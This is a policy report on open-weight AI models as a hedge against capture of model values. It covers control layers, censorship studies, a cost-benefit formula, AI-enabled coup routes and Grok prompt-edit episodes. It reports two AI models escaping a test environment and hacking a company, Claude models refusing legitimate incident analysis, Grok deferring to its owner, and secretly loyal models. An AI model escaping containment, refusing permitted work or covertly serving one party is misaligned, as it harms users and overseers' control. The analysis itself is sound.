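# Open weights as a hedge against state or corporate capture of AI model values

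## What open weights are and how a model's values can be captured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and this training sets billions of numbers called weights. The weights and the code to run them make up the model. Open weights are weights that anyone may download and run on their own machines.

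Most people use AI through a provider, a company that runs a model on its own computers and offers it as a website or an app. The provider can change how the model answers, and so can a government with power over the provider. Some people propose open weights as a hedge against this, because independent copies would survive whatever happened to the provider. A hedge, like insurance, means accepting drawbacks now in return for protection if a particular bad outcome occurs. With open weights, the drawbacks begin on the day of release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an overview of the debate that a developer cannot close a model again after opening it, or control who uses the copies or what they do with them.

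### Closed models, open weights and open source

A closed model is one whose weights stay private. Users send it questions over the internet, and the developer decides who may do so and whether anyone may modify it. CSET defines an open model as one whose weights are available, though open models differ considerably in what else is released with them.

Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has written a counterpart for AI. This definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few developers meet this standard.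 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the required information about the data.

Some models are fully open. Ai2 (2025), an American research institute, released its Olmo 3 models along with all 5.9 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of their training data. Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), publish the data, code and weights of the Apertus model. Openness comes in degrees, and the European Open Source AI Index scores models separately on their data, weights, code, documentation and licences.

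The distinction matters for capture because weights are nearly unreadable. Someone who has only the weights can run, question and alter the model, but cannot look up which documents the developer discarded or which answers it rewarded.

### The layers of control

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe a "control stack" of three stages: the choice of training data, the training that follows, and the controls applied while the model runs. To see which controls no longer apply to a downloaded copy, it helps to split the third stage into the system prompt and filters, and to add two layers outside the software: the usage policy and the decision about who gets access.

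| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | In a copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer; indirectly, anyone who publishes enough text | Slowly, through a new training run | Present, and hard to undo |
| Post-training | The developer; anyone who retrains a copy | Every few months for major updates | Present, and partly editable |
| System prompt | The developer, the provider, businesses that build on the model | Within hours | Absent; the holder writes their own |
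| Filters | The provider | Quickly, without retraining | Absent |
| Usage policy | The provider | On publication of new terms | Absent, though a licence may bind the holder in law |
| Access | The provider or a government | At once | The copy still runs, though a state may outlaw it |

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether Taiwan is an independent country. Beijing claims the island, which has its own elected government.

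A model's answers depend first on its training data. If most of the Chinese-language text about Taiwan calls it a province, the model will lean towards that word. Developers select this text but do not write it, so outsiders influence it too. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) matched 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in an open training corpus (1.64%) to media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They then trained an open-weight model, Llama-2-13b, further on such media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The questions concerned China's leaders, institutions and politics, but the effect is presumably similar for questions about Taiwan.

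A developer can also leave text out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats, to produce an open-weight model that would lack the knowledge even after tampering. The purpose was safety, but the method doesn't depend on the subject. A developer could drop the history of Taiwan's elections in the same way, and every downloaded copy would lack that material until someone supplied it.

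Post-training, which follows this first large pass, turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. Then the model writes its own answers, the company scores them on a set of reward signals, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whoever chooses the signals can reward an account of both governments' claims, a recital of Beijing's position, or a refusal. Researchers call outright refusal "hard censorship" and use "soft censorship" for omission, deflection and slanted answers. In China, the regulator takes part directly. According to reporting that Ball and Hackemann cite, it requires providers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism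 of the Communist Party.

Researchers disagree about whether pre-training or post-training does more to shape a model's politics. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares models before and after post-training and concludes that geopolitical bias enters in post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that political stances in the training data correlate strongly with a model's behaviour, and that in most models the correlation exists before post-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) partly supports both views. In Olmo 3, one component of the bias it measured stayed near its original level throughout, while another grew at every later stage, and the total rose from 35.8% after the first round of post-training to 51.5% after the last. These studies measure different kinds of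 bias, so they may all be right. For someone who has a copy of the weights, the dispute matters mostly because it affects how hard a bias is to fix. Both kinds of training shape the weights, but redoing post-training costs far less than starting again with new data.

The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that a provider places before every conversation. One added sentence could instruct the model to describe Taiwan as part of China. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which the developer writes the base prompt and businesses append their own text, often without seeing what the others wrote, while the user sees none of it. Most providers keep the text confidential, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), and some have disclosed it only after public pressure.

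Developers can also change the system prompt very quickly. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, and OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday to limit the damage. Restoring the earlier model took about 24 hours. Owners have also changed system prompts for political reasons, as happened with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

It is less clear how firmly a prompt controls a model. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what prompts can achieve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the method fallible but says it can make a "substantial difference" to political answers. Most prompts have little to do with politics. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 prompts from 62 companies and found mainly operational detail, with much less about values or refusals. Those prompts were leaked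 and reconstructed, so they may not be typical.

Filters are separate programs that the provider runs around the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 politically sensitive queries to five Chinese chatbots, in English and two forms of written Chinese, and recorded the traffic between the user's machine and the companies' servers. They found filters acting on the question, the web search and the finished answer. In some cases the server had sent a nearly complete response before the block took effect. Our student might watch an answer about Taiwan appear and then vanish. The service would have withheld an answer that the model had produced, so a model's weights can be less restricted than the product built on them.

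The last two layers, usage policy and access, don't change the model's answers. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a service. A provider could, for example, forbid campaign material about Taiwanese independence and close the accounts of people who write it. Access rules determine who may have an account. Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese services commonly require a code sent by text message, and that some accept only mainland phone numbers, which are tied to identity cards. Governments also restrict access. In 2023, China blocked Hugging Face, a leading site for downloading open models, as Ball and Hackemann recount. People who already had a copy could keep using it, but the block made new copies harder to get.

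### Altering a downloaded copy

A downloaded copy of a model contains the results of its training up to its release, so capturing the provider later does not change the copy. If someone captured the developer before the release, the copy carries the effects, and its holder has to find and correct them.

The usual tool is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. It needs far less computing power than the original training. One group can use it to reduce a model's political refusals, and another can use it to add new ones. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing this as peeling a filter off a neutral core. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it can also change things nobody meant to change.

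Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often a small model on a large one. The Swiss team used it to help make Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models. A distilled model can pick up the original's restrictions along with its abilities. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the political censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reappeared in models distilled from it.

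Abliteration is a more direct intervention. Researchers locate the internal signal associated with refusing and edit the weights to suppress it, so the model declines fewer questions. This does not supply facts that the training data lacked. It also does not correct a fluent but one-sided answer to the Taiwan question, because the model was not refusing to answer.

### What counts as capture

In this report, "model values" means the stable pattern, present in every model, in what it asserts, favours, refuses and helps with. Lin argues that there is no value-neutral baseline to recover, since the training data reflects the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, go further and propose dropping the word "bias" for most uses of language models, because it implies an unbiased standard that does not exist. They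 would ask what position a model takes, who owns it and who can contest it.

Capture means that a state, an owner or a small group alters a model's values, or access to the model, to serve its own ends against the interests of users or the public. A departure from neutrality is not enough. This definition does not fully separate capture from ordinary regulation and product design. Ball and Hackemann class controls as misuse when they violate recognised human rights, or when they serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who have "no visibility into, or recourse against, those decisions". Their wording suggests asking whether the change was secret, whose interests it served, and whether the people affected could contest it.

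Secrecy is the easiest sign of capture to check, but the least conclusive. Anthropic trains its models to treat political viewpoints even-handedly, repeats the instruction in a system prompt, and publishes the prompt. Users who dislike the policy can read it, object, and switch to another model, so it is a design choice rather than capture. But publishing a policy doesn't rule out capture. China's rules for generative AI state publicly that services must "uphold the core socialist values", and Chinese users have little means of challenging them. Secrecy doesn't prove capture either, since many confidential prompts contain only harmless material such as formatting instructions.

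Deciding whose interests an omission serves takes more judgement. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes content that is genuinely harmful from content excluded to serve an institution. *R1dacted* (2025) suggests a practical check: put the same question to models with different owners. Nearly all models refuse to help someone build a bomb, and the paper calls such shared refusals global. A refusal that only one owner's model gives is local, and points to that owner's policy. The check detects nothing if every provider gives way to the same pressure. Ball and Hackemann think this could happen, because a company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest government's rules to all its users than to maintain regional versions.

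The main difference between regulation and capture is whether people can contest the control. If an elected legislature passes a law against specified harms and an independent court can strike it down, that is regulation even to those who think it a bad law. A private order to a provider that nobody outside can see or appeal is much harder to defend, whatever its content.

A model's values can change without anyone capturing them. OpenAI released its sycophantic update without proactively announcing it, but the company was trying to improve the product and partly blamed a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up ratings. State media in training data is harder to classify. The Chinese state produced that text for its own purposes, presumably with human readers in mind, and foreign developers collected it along with other text. Waight and colleagues conclude that states now have a stronger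 incentive to control media in the hope of shaping models. A state that acted on that incentive would be trying to capture models' values, even if no developer cooperated.

### Values, access and privacy

Value capture is one risk of depending on a provider. The provider may also cut users off, or record what they ask and pass it on. Open weights help more with some of these risks than with others.

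A copy of the weights protects against later changes to a model's values by preserving the model as released, including its faults. It protects more fully against loss of access, but only for people with a machine able to run the model, and many people don't have one. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and a research firm, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle.

Privacy depends on where the model runs. CSCS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus for an in-house translation service, so that sensitive government documents never go to a commercial provider. The student gets the same privacy only if she runs the model at home. If she uses an open-weight model on somebody else's website, the host can read her question about Taiwan, put its own system prompt in front of it and filter the reply. Because the weights are open, she can still take the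 question to another host that runs the same model.

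## The argument for the hedge, its premises and the main objections

The student can take her question elsewhere because nobody holds the only copy of the model. Advocates of the hedge apply the same reasoning to a whole society. Parts of their argument, and most of the doubts about it, predate ChatGPT.

### Earlier debates on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two problems that very advanced AI would raise: the control problem of making a system do what its designers intend, and the political problem of getting the people who hold it to use it for the common good. He thought openness, by which he mostly meant publishing code and research, would help with part of the political problem. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, their remaining differences come from computing power and data, so more of them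 stay close to the front and a single developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits. A commentary published by the Future of Life Institute in the same period described the fear that one company might build a general AI and determine its values.

Bostrom also described ways openness might disappoint. Once everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, and it tends to belong to whoever was already rich or powerful. If hardware is plentiful and only one last insight is missing, openness could even let a small group with that insight build on everyone else's work and pull ahead. If openness keeps the race close, the leader would find it hard to pause for safety work. And laboratories that build on the same code may produce systems with the same flaw. This last point applies even more to open weights, since every downloaded copy of a model has the same defects.

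Publishing weights is a narrower kind of openness than Bostrom had in mind. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), recalls that he and other early critics of open AI expected anyone with a leading model to become a frontier laboratory. In fact, people can use a downloaded model but can't do much to advance it, because that takes enormous computing power. This makes a release less dangerous than the critics feared, but it also weakens the hedge, because the model becomes outdated and the people who downloaded it can't build its successor.

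*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines how far openness spreads control over AI by separating four meanings of "democratising" it: wider participation in development, wider use, a wider share of the profits, and a say in how AI is governed. Openness helps most with development and least with governance. Even in development, the company that releases a model keeps much of its influence, because it can absorb outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire from the community that made them. Seger and colleagues add that the decision to release is itself made by a private company, and that the public should have more influence over it.

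*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument closest to the hedge. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may say and do. Open weights let other people modify that behaviour, which spreads the power to define what is acceptable. The hedge depends on a release being permanent, which Seger and colleagues treat chiefly as a danger. If a developer could recall the copies, anyone who captured the developer could recall them too.

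### The premises

Assembled from these pieces, the argument has six premises.

1. There is a real chance that a state, an owner or a small group will capture the main providers.
2. Capture would do serious harm, and people with an independent model could avoid some of it.
3. The independent copy has sound values, or its holders can repair them.
4. The copy is capable enough for the work that people would need it to do.
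5. People can still obtain and run the copy after the capture.
6. The protection is worth more than the harm that the release adds, and no safer measure would protect people as well.

If all six premises hold, developers have a reason to publish weights and governments have a reason to let them. Premises 3, 4 and 5 must be true of the same copy at the same time. A capable model that carries its maker's censorship would not work as a hedge, and neither would an uncensored model that only a data centre can run.

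How capable a copy must be depends on the work. The student needs only a fairly modest model to learn about Taiwan's elections, while an opposition party facing a ministry with thousands of AI agents needs a far better one. Companies have already fallen back on open weights for demanding work. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that staff investigating the break-in first tried Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The staff then got useful results from a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. In this case a technically skilled organisation used an independent copy to get round a provider's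 restrictions, although nobody had captured the provider.

Advocates also sometimes conclude more than the premises support. A society that wants a fallback needs only a few good open-weight models from different developers, which doesn't require every developer to publish every model.

### Positions in 2026

Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, ties the argument most directly to authoritarian rule. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (November 2026), he imagines a dissident planning the next day's protest on her laptop. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her queries, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. She may also be unable to open a paid account, because providers generally want a credit card from a bank they trust. A model running on her own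 laptop avoids these problems.

Gladstein writes mostly about privacy and access and says less about a provider changing a model's values. He overstates his case when he writes that no one can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face, since China blocked that site in 2023. He also concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need.

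Well over a hundred companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. Their reasons are mainly commercial. Open weights intensify competition, lower costs and keep customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories do not discuss political capture, but one of their arguments applies to it. They warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and a provider whose failure would hurt everyone is also an attractive target for capture. They accept that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse.

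Signatories also had business reasons for signing. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026) finds self-interest on every side of the debate. Nvidia gains when many customers train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Closed developers' valuations fall when a free model catches up. Academics like Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, depend on open models for their research. He thinks open models may reduce the concentration of power, but that both camps avoid the question of who pays for them.

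Alexander writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, because companies lend out closed models on their own terms. If AI becomes central to economic life, he thinks this difference in ownership could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". He is still neutral on whether to ban open weights, and he thinks there are other routes to the same freedom, though "fewer and harder" ones.

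Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter on July 27 in a statement that Anthropic published. He says the company has never sought a ban, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, and he considers it "irrelevant" to this fear whether anyone publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army and security police. His second fear is misuse, especially for biological weapons, and he thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed models in this respect. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

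Amodei's reply barely addresses premise 1. He considers authoritarian states that build their own AI, but not a government or an owner that imposes its will on an American provider. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski worries mainly about the power of the American companies. He cites an Anthropic policy under which the company could silently degrade answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to set it.

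### Who would pay for the next model

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued both for and against the hedge. In March 2026, as the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, he spoke with Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at Ai2, in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. He predicted a long struggle between citizens and governments over AI. Citizens would depend on it for their freedom of expression, while governments would have legitimate security concerns about it and would also want it as a means to power. In that struggle, he said, "open weight is the insurance policy". He added that officials abroad already feared an American president might switch off public services that ran on closed American models.

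Even then he doubted that anyone would keep paying for the insurance, because developers needed a reason beyond goodwill to give away something so expensive. One possibility was an international consortium financed by sovereign wealth and pension funds, which he called "a socialist outcome" and did not want.

By July, Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best public models of early 2026. Ball now wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, and that a world that relied on them would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as "digital public infrastructure". OpenAI signed the open letter soon afterwards, so Ball's view was evidently not the company's public position.

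In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) quotes and rejects these claims. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. This definition does not imply that a state must provide it. Companies and volunteers built Linux, the free operating system behind much cloud computing, and businesses make money from the products around it. Stout also argues against Ball that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier models, and that if customers stop paying, the frontier models were not worth their price.

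The second half of the dilemma overlooks the free-rider problem. Customers may sensibly choose a free copy this year even if they would be worse off if nobody paid to develop the original. This is the stronger reading of Ball's claim. The comparison with Linux also has limits. Artzi points out that open-source software runs largely on donated labour, while training a model takes costly hardware and energy. Lambert doubts that any company will give away something that costs a trillion dollars to make in order to sell more of something else. And if open developers distil closed models, as US officials say Moonshot did, then closed developers are already covering part of the open developers' costs.

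Some supporters of openness would welcome a version of the outcome that Ball fears. According to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), open-weight models "often remain inert for most users", who lack the machines to run them. Public AI, which published the same argument, says accountable institutions such as governments, universities and nonprofits must host and maintain models. Konwinski wants a research commons funded by public, philanthropic and corporate money.

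Of the hedge's premises, state funding would most weaken premise 3. A government that pays for training can choose the data and the post-training, and may build in its own preferences. But it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, and several governments funding rival models would be harder to capture than one. Outsiders can also search the training data of a fully open, publicly funded model such as Apertus for signs of the government's preferences. Artzi suspects that the Chinese state subsidises China's open-model companies and so gains influence over them. If he is right, some of the world's best fallback models already depend on state support.

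### A simple model of the hedge's value

The premises translate into a short formula:

value = p × B × (v × s × a) − C

Here p is the chance of capture, and B is the loss that working independent models could avert if capture happened. Premises 3 to 5 correspond to v, the chance that the copy's values are sound or repairable; s, the chance that it is capable enough; and a, the chance that people can still run it. C is the expected harm that the release adds. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk and measure it against what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as web search.

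Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1, v is 0.7, s is 0.5 and a is 0.6. Nobody has measured these values. The last three each look fairly favourable, but their product is only 0.21. Multiplying that by p and B gives 0.021B, so the release is worthwhile as a hedge only if the avertable loss is at least about 48 times the added harm.

The calculation assumes that a doesn't depend on who the captor is, which is unrealistic. An owner who takes over a company can't outlaw copies of the weights, but a state that captures providers may well try. If a falls to 0.2, the value before C falls to 0.007B.

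| Illustrative case | a | Value before C | How large B must be to cover C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies stay legal | 0.6 | 0.021B | About 48 times C |
| Owner and state capture equally likely | 0.4 on average | 0.014B | About 71 times C |
| The captor outlaws copies | 0.2 | 0.007B | About 143 times C |

How much a ban would reduce access is disputed. According to Palladium, an American magazine, a complete ban on open-weight models is nearly impossible because they are easy to obtain. Stout lists legal obstacles in the United States. Putting a foreign developer on the government's trade blacklist restricts exports to that developer, but doesn't stop an American from downloading its model. Freely published software generally falls outside the export rules. The emergency-powers law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions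 on TikTok.

A government could also discourage use without a ban. Ball expects the administration to create enough "regulatory risk" around Chinese models to deter companies. A hospital or newspaper with lawyers would stop using such a model long before a hobbyist did. Alexander expects outright bans once criminals have used open weights in a serious attack. Stout's legal obstacles work only while courts are independent and officials obey them. Anyone powerful enough to capture every major provider may have captured the courts first, so the legal protection is weakest when people would most need the copies.

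There is also a tradeoff between capability and access, so choosing a larger model raises s but lowers a. Gladstein's activists can run a small model on a phone, but it won't do what they need. Lambert guesses that a very large open model might take eighty server nodes and cost $100,000 a day to run. Few dissidents could pay for that, and the state could pressure any hosting company that ran the model for them.

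The formula leaves out the ordinary benefits of openness, such as cheaper products and easier research, so a negative result would mean only that the hedge can't justify a release by itself. Companies that publish weights for commercial reasons provide the protection as a by-product, for as long as those reasons last. The result also depends heavily on B, and someone who assumes a large enough B can justify almost any release. Someone could also reject almost any release by assuming a large enough C, since a release might contribute to a catastrophe too.

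### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

The largest losses anyone counts under B would come from a seizure of state power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It identifies three routes to a takeover, and open weights would affect each one differently.

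On the first route, leaders replace people with AI that is loyal to them. Even a dictator today needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order or leak it. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and prevail during a crisis, when there is little time for scrutiny. Open weights offer almost no defence here. The army decides which model runs its robots, and an honest model on a citizen's laptop doesn't change the robots' orders. Open weights could even make this route easier. Forethought wants AI companies to write limits into their government contracts and train their models to refuse help with a coup, but a leader who can fine-tune a published model for obedience doesn't need any company's consent.

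On the second route, the loyalty is secret. An executive could have a model trained to serve him while it appears to serve its users, and then have it pass that loyalty on to its successors. Eventually a military might buy systems that obey someone outside the chain of command. Published weights help somewhat, because outsiders can examine them. But Forethought says that auditors also need the training data, and ideally the training code and its history, which most open releases omit. If the executive acted before the release, every downloaded copy has the secret loyalty. Publication is better at exposing later tampering. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and storing it in several places. Public copies would serve the same purpose for models with published weights, but not for a model that never left the laboratory or the defence ministry.

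Independent models could also monitor one another. Forethought expects this to work only if several projects have similar capabilities, since a much weaker monitor may miss what a stronger system is hiding. The models would need different origins too, given Bostrom's warning about shared flaws. A model distilled from a compromised one would be a poor monitor.

The third route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have far better AI than everybody else and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. Open weights are best suited to countering this route. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, different groups could keep each other in check, and it recommends sharing general-purpose and strategic abilities with the public where possible. But it recommends limiting military capabilities to a small number of overseers and giving hacking capabilities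 first to the people who secure critical systems.

Even on this route, the protection depends on two conditions. First, the public model has to be close to the best private one. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up AI research, those months could become an enormous lead. Second, computing power has to be spread among many actors. Forethought warns that sharing a model may not be enough if a few actors hold most of the computing power needed to get the best results from it. A ministry that can run a million copies of a model has a great advantage over a newspaper that can run ten copies of the same model.

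Open weights therefore offer some protection against exclusive access, partial help in exposing secret loyalties, and almost no protection against an army of obedient machines. They are better suited to countering the slower erosion of democracy that Forethought also describes, in which a leader uses propaganda, legal manoeuvres and control of information to weaken the checks on his power. Citizens are harder to outmanoeuvre in this way if they can still get frank answers and competent legal or strategic advice from open models.

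### Captors can use the weights too

Anyone can use published weights. A security ministry or an army can download the same model as a dissident, remove its refusals and use it for surveillance.

One reply is that the most dangerous captors gain little from open weights. A state that controls a leading provider already has a better model than the public one. Amodei's point about secret military models supports this reply. If a powerful state can build what it needs in secret, withholding weights from everyone else doesn't disarm it. A dissident has no such alternative, so releasing the weights adds more to her options than to the state's.

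The reply is much weaker for captors in the middle. The government of a small country, or a provincial strongman, may have no laboratory of its own and may be unable to get a foreign provider's help with repression, so an open model gives such a captor a new capability. Whether the release still helps the captor's opponents on balance depends on which tasks AI makes easier. It makes both reading a million private messages and writing a legal appeal easier, but the state has more computers and usually has the messages. The signatories of the July letter assume that defenders gain from having the same tools as attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. There seems to be no general answer. In the formula, the harm from these captors belongs in C.

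### Weights already released persist

Open models are already on many machines, and no policy will remove them. People would still have them even if a government banned new releases. The decision to release the next model therefore doesn't affect the hedge that exists today, and an advocate who credits that release with all of B is counting protection that people already have.

The formula needs a small change to reflect this. If the old and new copies are equally sound and equally easy to run, the new release is worth

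p × B × v × a × (s of the new copy − s of the old copy) − C

With the earlier illustrative numbers, if the old copy's s is 0.4 and the new one's is 0.5, the release adds 0.0042B, a fifth of the original figure. C also shrinks, because it now includes only the harm that the new weights make possible and the old ones did not.

Advocates can answer that old copies lose value as their knowledge goes out of date, the captor's models improve, and people come to need things the old copies can't do. If releases stopped and the old copy's s fell to 0.1, a new release would add 0.0168B, four times as much as before. A permanent end to releases would therefore gradually weaken the protection, even though one more model matters little while others keep appearing.

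How quickly that happens again depends on the task. Taiwan's past elections will not change, so a model from 2026 could answer the student's question about them for decades. The same model would become obsolete much sooner for a movement that needs AI agents to match a government's, and most of the value of the next release lies in cases like this. These also tend to be the cases where misuse would do the most harm, because an agent that can plan, write software and find security flaws for an opposition movement would be useful to criminals too.

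## Case reports of owners changing how a model answers

The hedge assumes, first, that someone may capture the main providers. The simplest way would be for an owner to rewrite their own chatbot's instructions, and most of the public evidence for that concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. People can question Grok privately or on X, Musk's social network, where it replies publicly under their posts.

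### Four episodes in 2025

In February 2025, users of X noticed a new line in Grok's publicly readable system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who had acted without asking anyone and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. When Fortune put the question to Grok, it replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation", so the instruction had been suppressing something the model could readily produce. Of the four episodes, this one comes closest to capture because the line protected the owner and a political ally from criticism.

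On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone changed the prompt for the Grok bot that replies on X. Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the country's white minority. The following evening xAI announced that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported the company as saying that it had reversed the change and that whoever made it had bypassed its review process. xAI promised stricter checks and began posting its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the people responsible. xAI also never released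 the altered prompt, and outsiders have only the company's own statement as evidence that nobody senior approved the change.

Musk, xAI's owner, publicly backed the July changes. In June he had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" in an answer about right-wing violence and promised to fix it. xAI rewrote the prompt around the July 4 weekend. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new prompt told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline for a time, according to PolitiFact, then apologised and withdrew the instruction. On 15 July the company restored a prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. Because Musk had announced the overhaul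 himself, xAI could hardly blame a rogue employee for its direction, though Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether Musk was behind the individual edits.

Musk also intervened over individual answers. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and the answer was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WBUR (2025) reported that the answer then changed to "low fertility rates", one of Musk's favourite themes.

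The fourth episode began with the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July. The model displays its reasoning, and users saw it search X for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel, abortion or immigration, but not one about the best type of mango. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars. Nothing in the published prompt asked for this. xAI blamed nobody. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), it said the model reasoned that it was an AI built by xAI and had no opinions of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to match them. By 15 July xAI had added a line telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions. It had also promised "a fix to the underlying model", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok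 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 came to defer to its owner through training and the information it had about itself, without anyone ordering it to. That deference would still serve an owner's interests.

### The New York Times test

In September 2025 The New York Times published a test of how far the prompt changes had moved Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface that lets outside software query a model, and attached the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when given the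 16 May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt.

With the 11 July prompt, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Most of these were about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. So the edits that gave Musk the answers he wanted on the economy coincided with a move away from his views on abortion.

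The reporters also asked the same questions of a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the most useful result for the hedge because it suggests that the public Grok's slant came from the prompt and that the weights alone would have given fairly ordinary answers. The evidence is modest, since it covers only 41 questions and relies on reconstructions of the older versions instead of answers recorded at the time.

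The prompt edits worked within days. On 8 July Grok's answer on the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and by 11 July it was two. But editing a prompt is imprecise, as the third of answers that moved left suggests, and anyone who can read the prompt can see what the owner tried to do. Retraining leaves no such instruction to read, and its effects carry over into downloaded copies of the model. Open weights therefore protect people better against prompt edits than against retraining.

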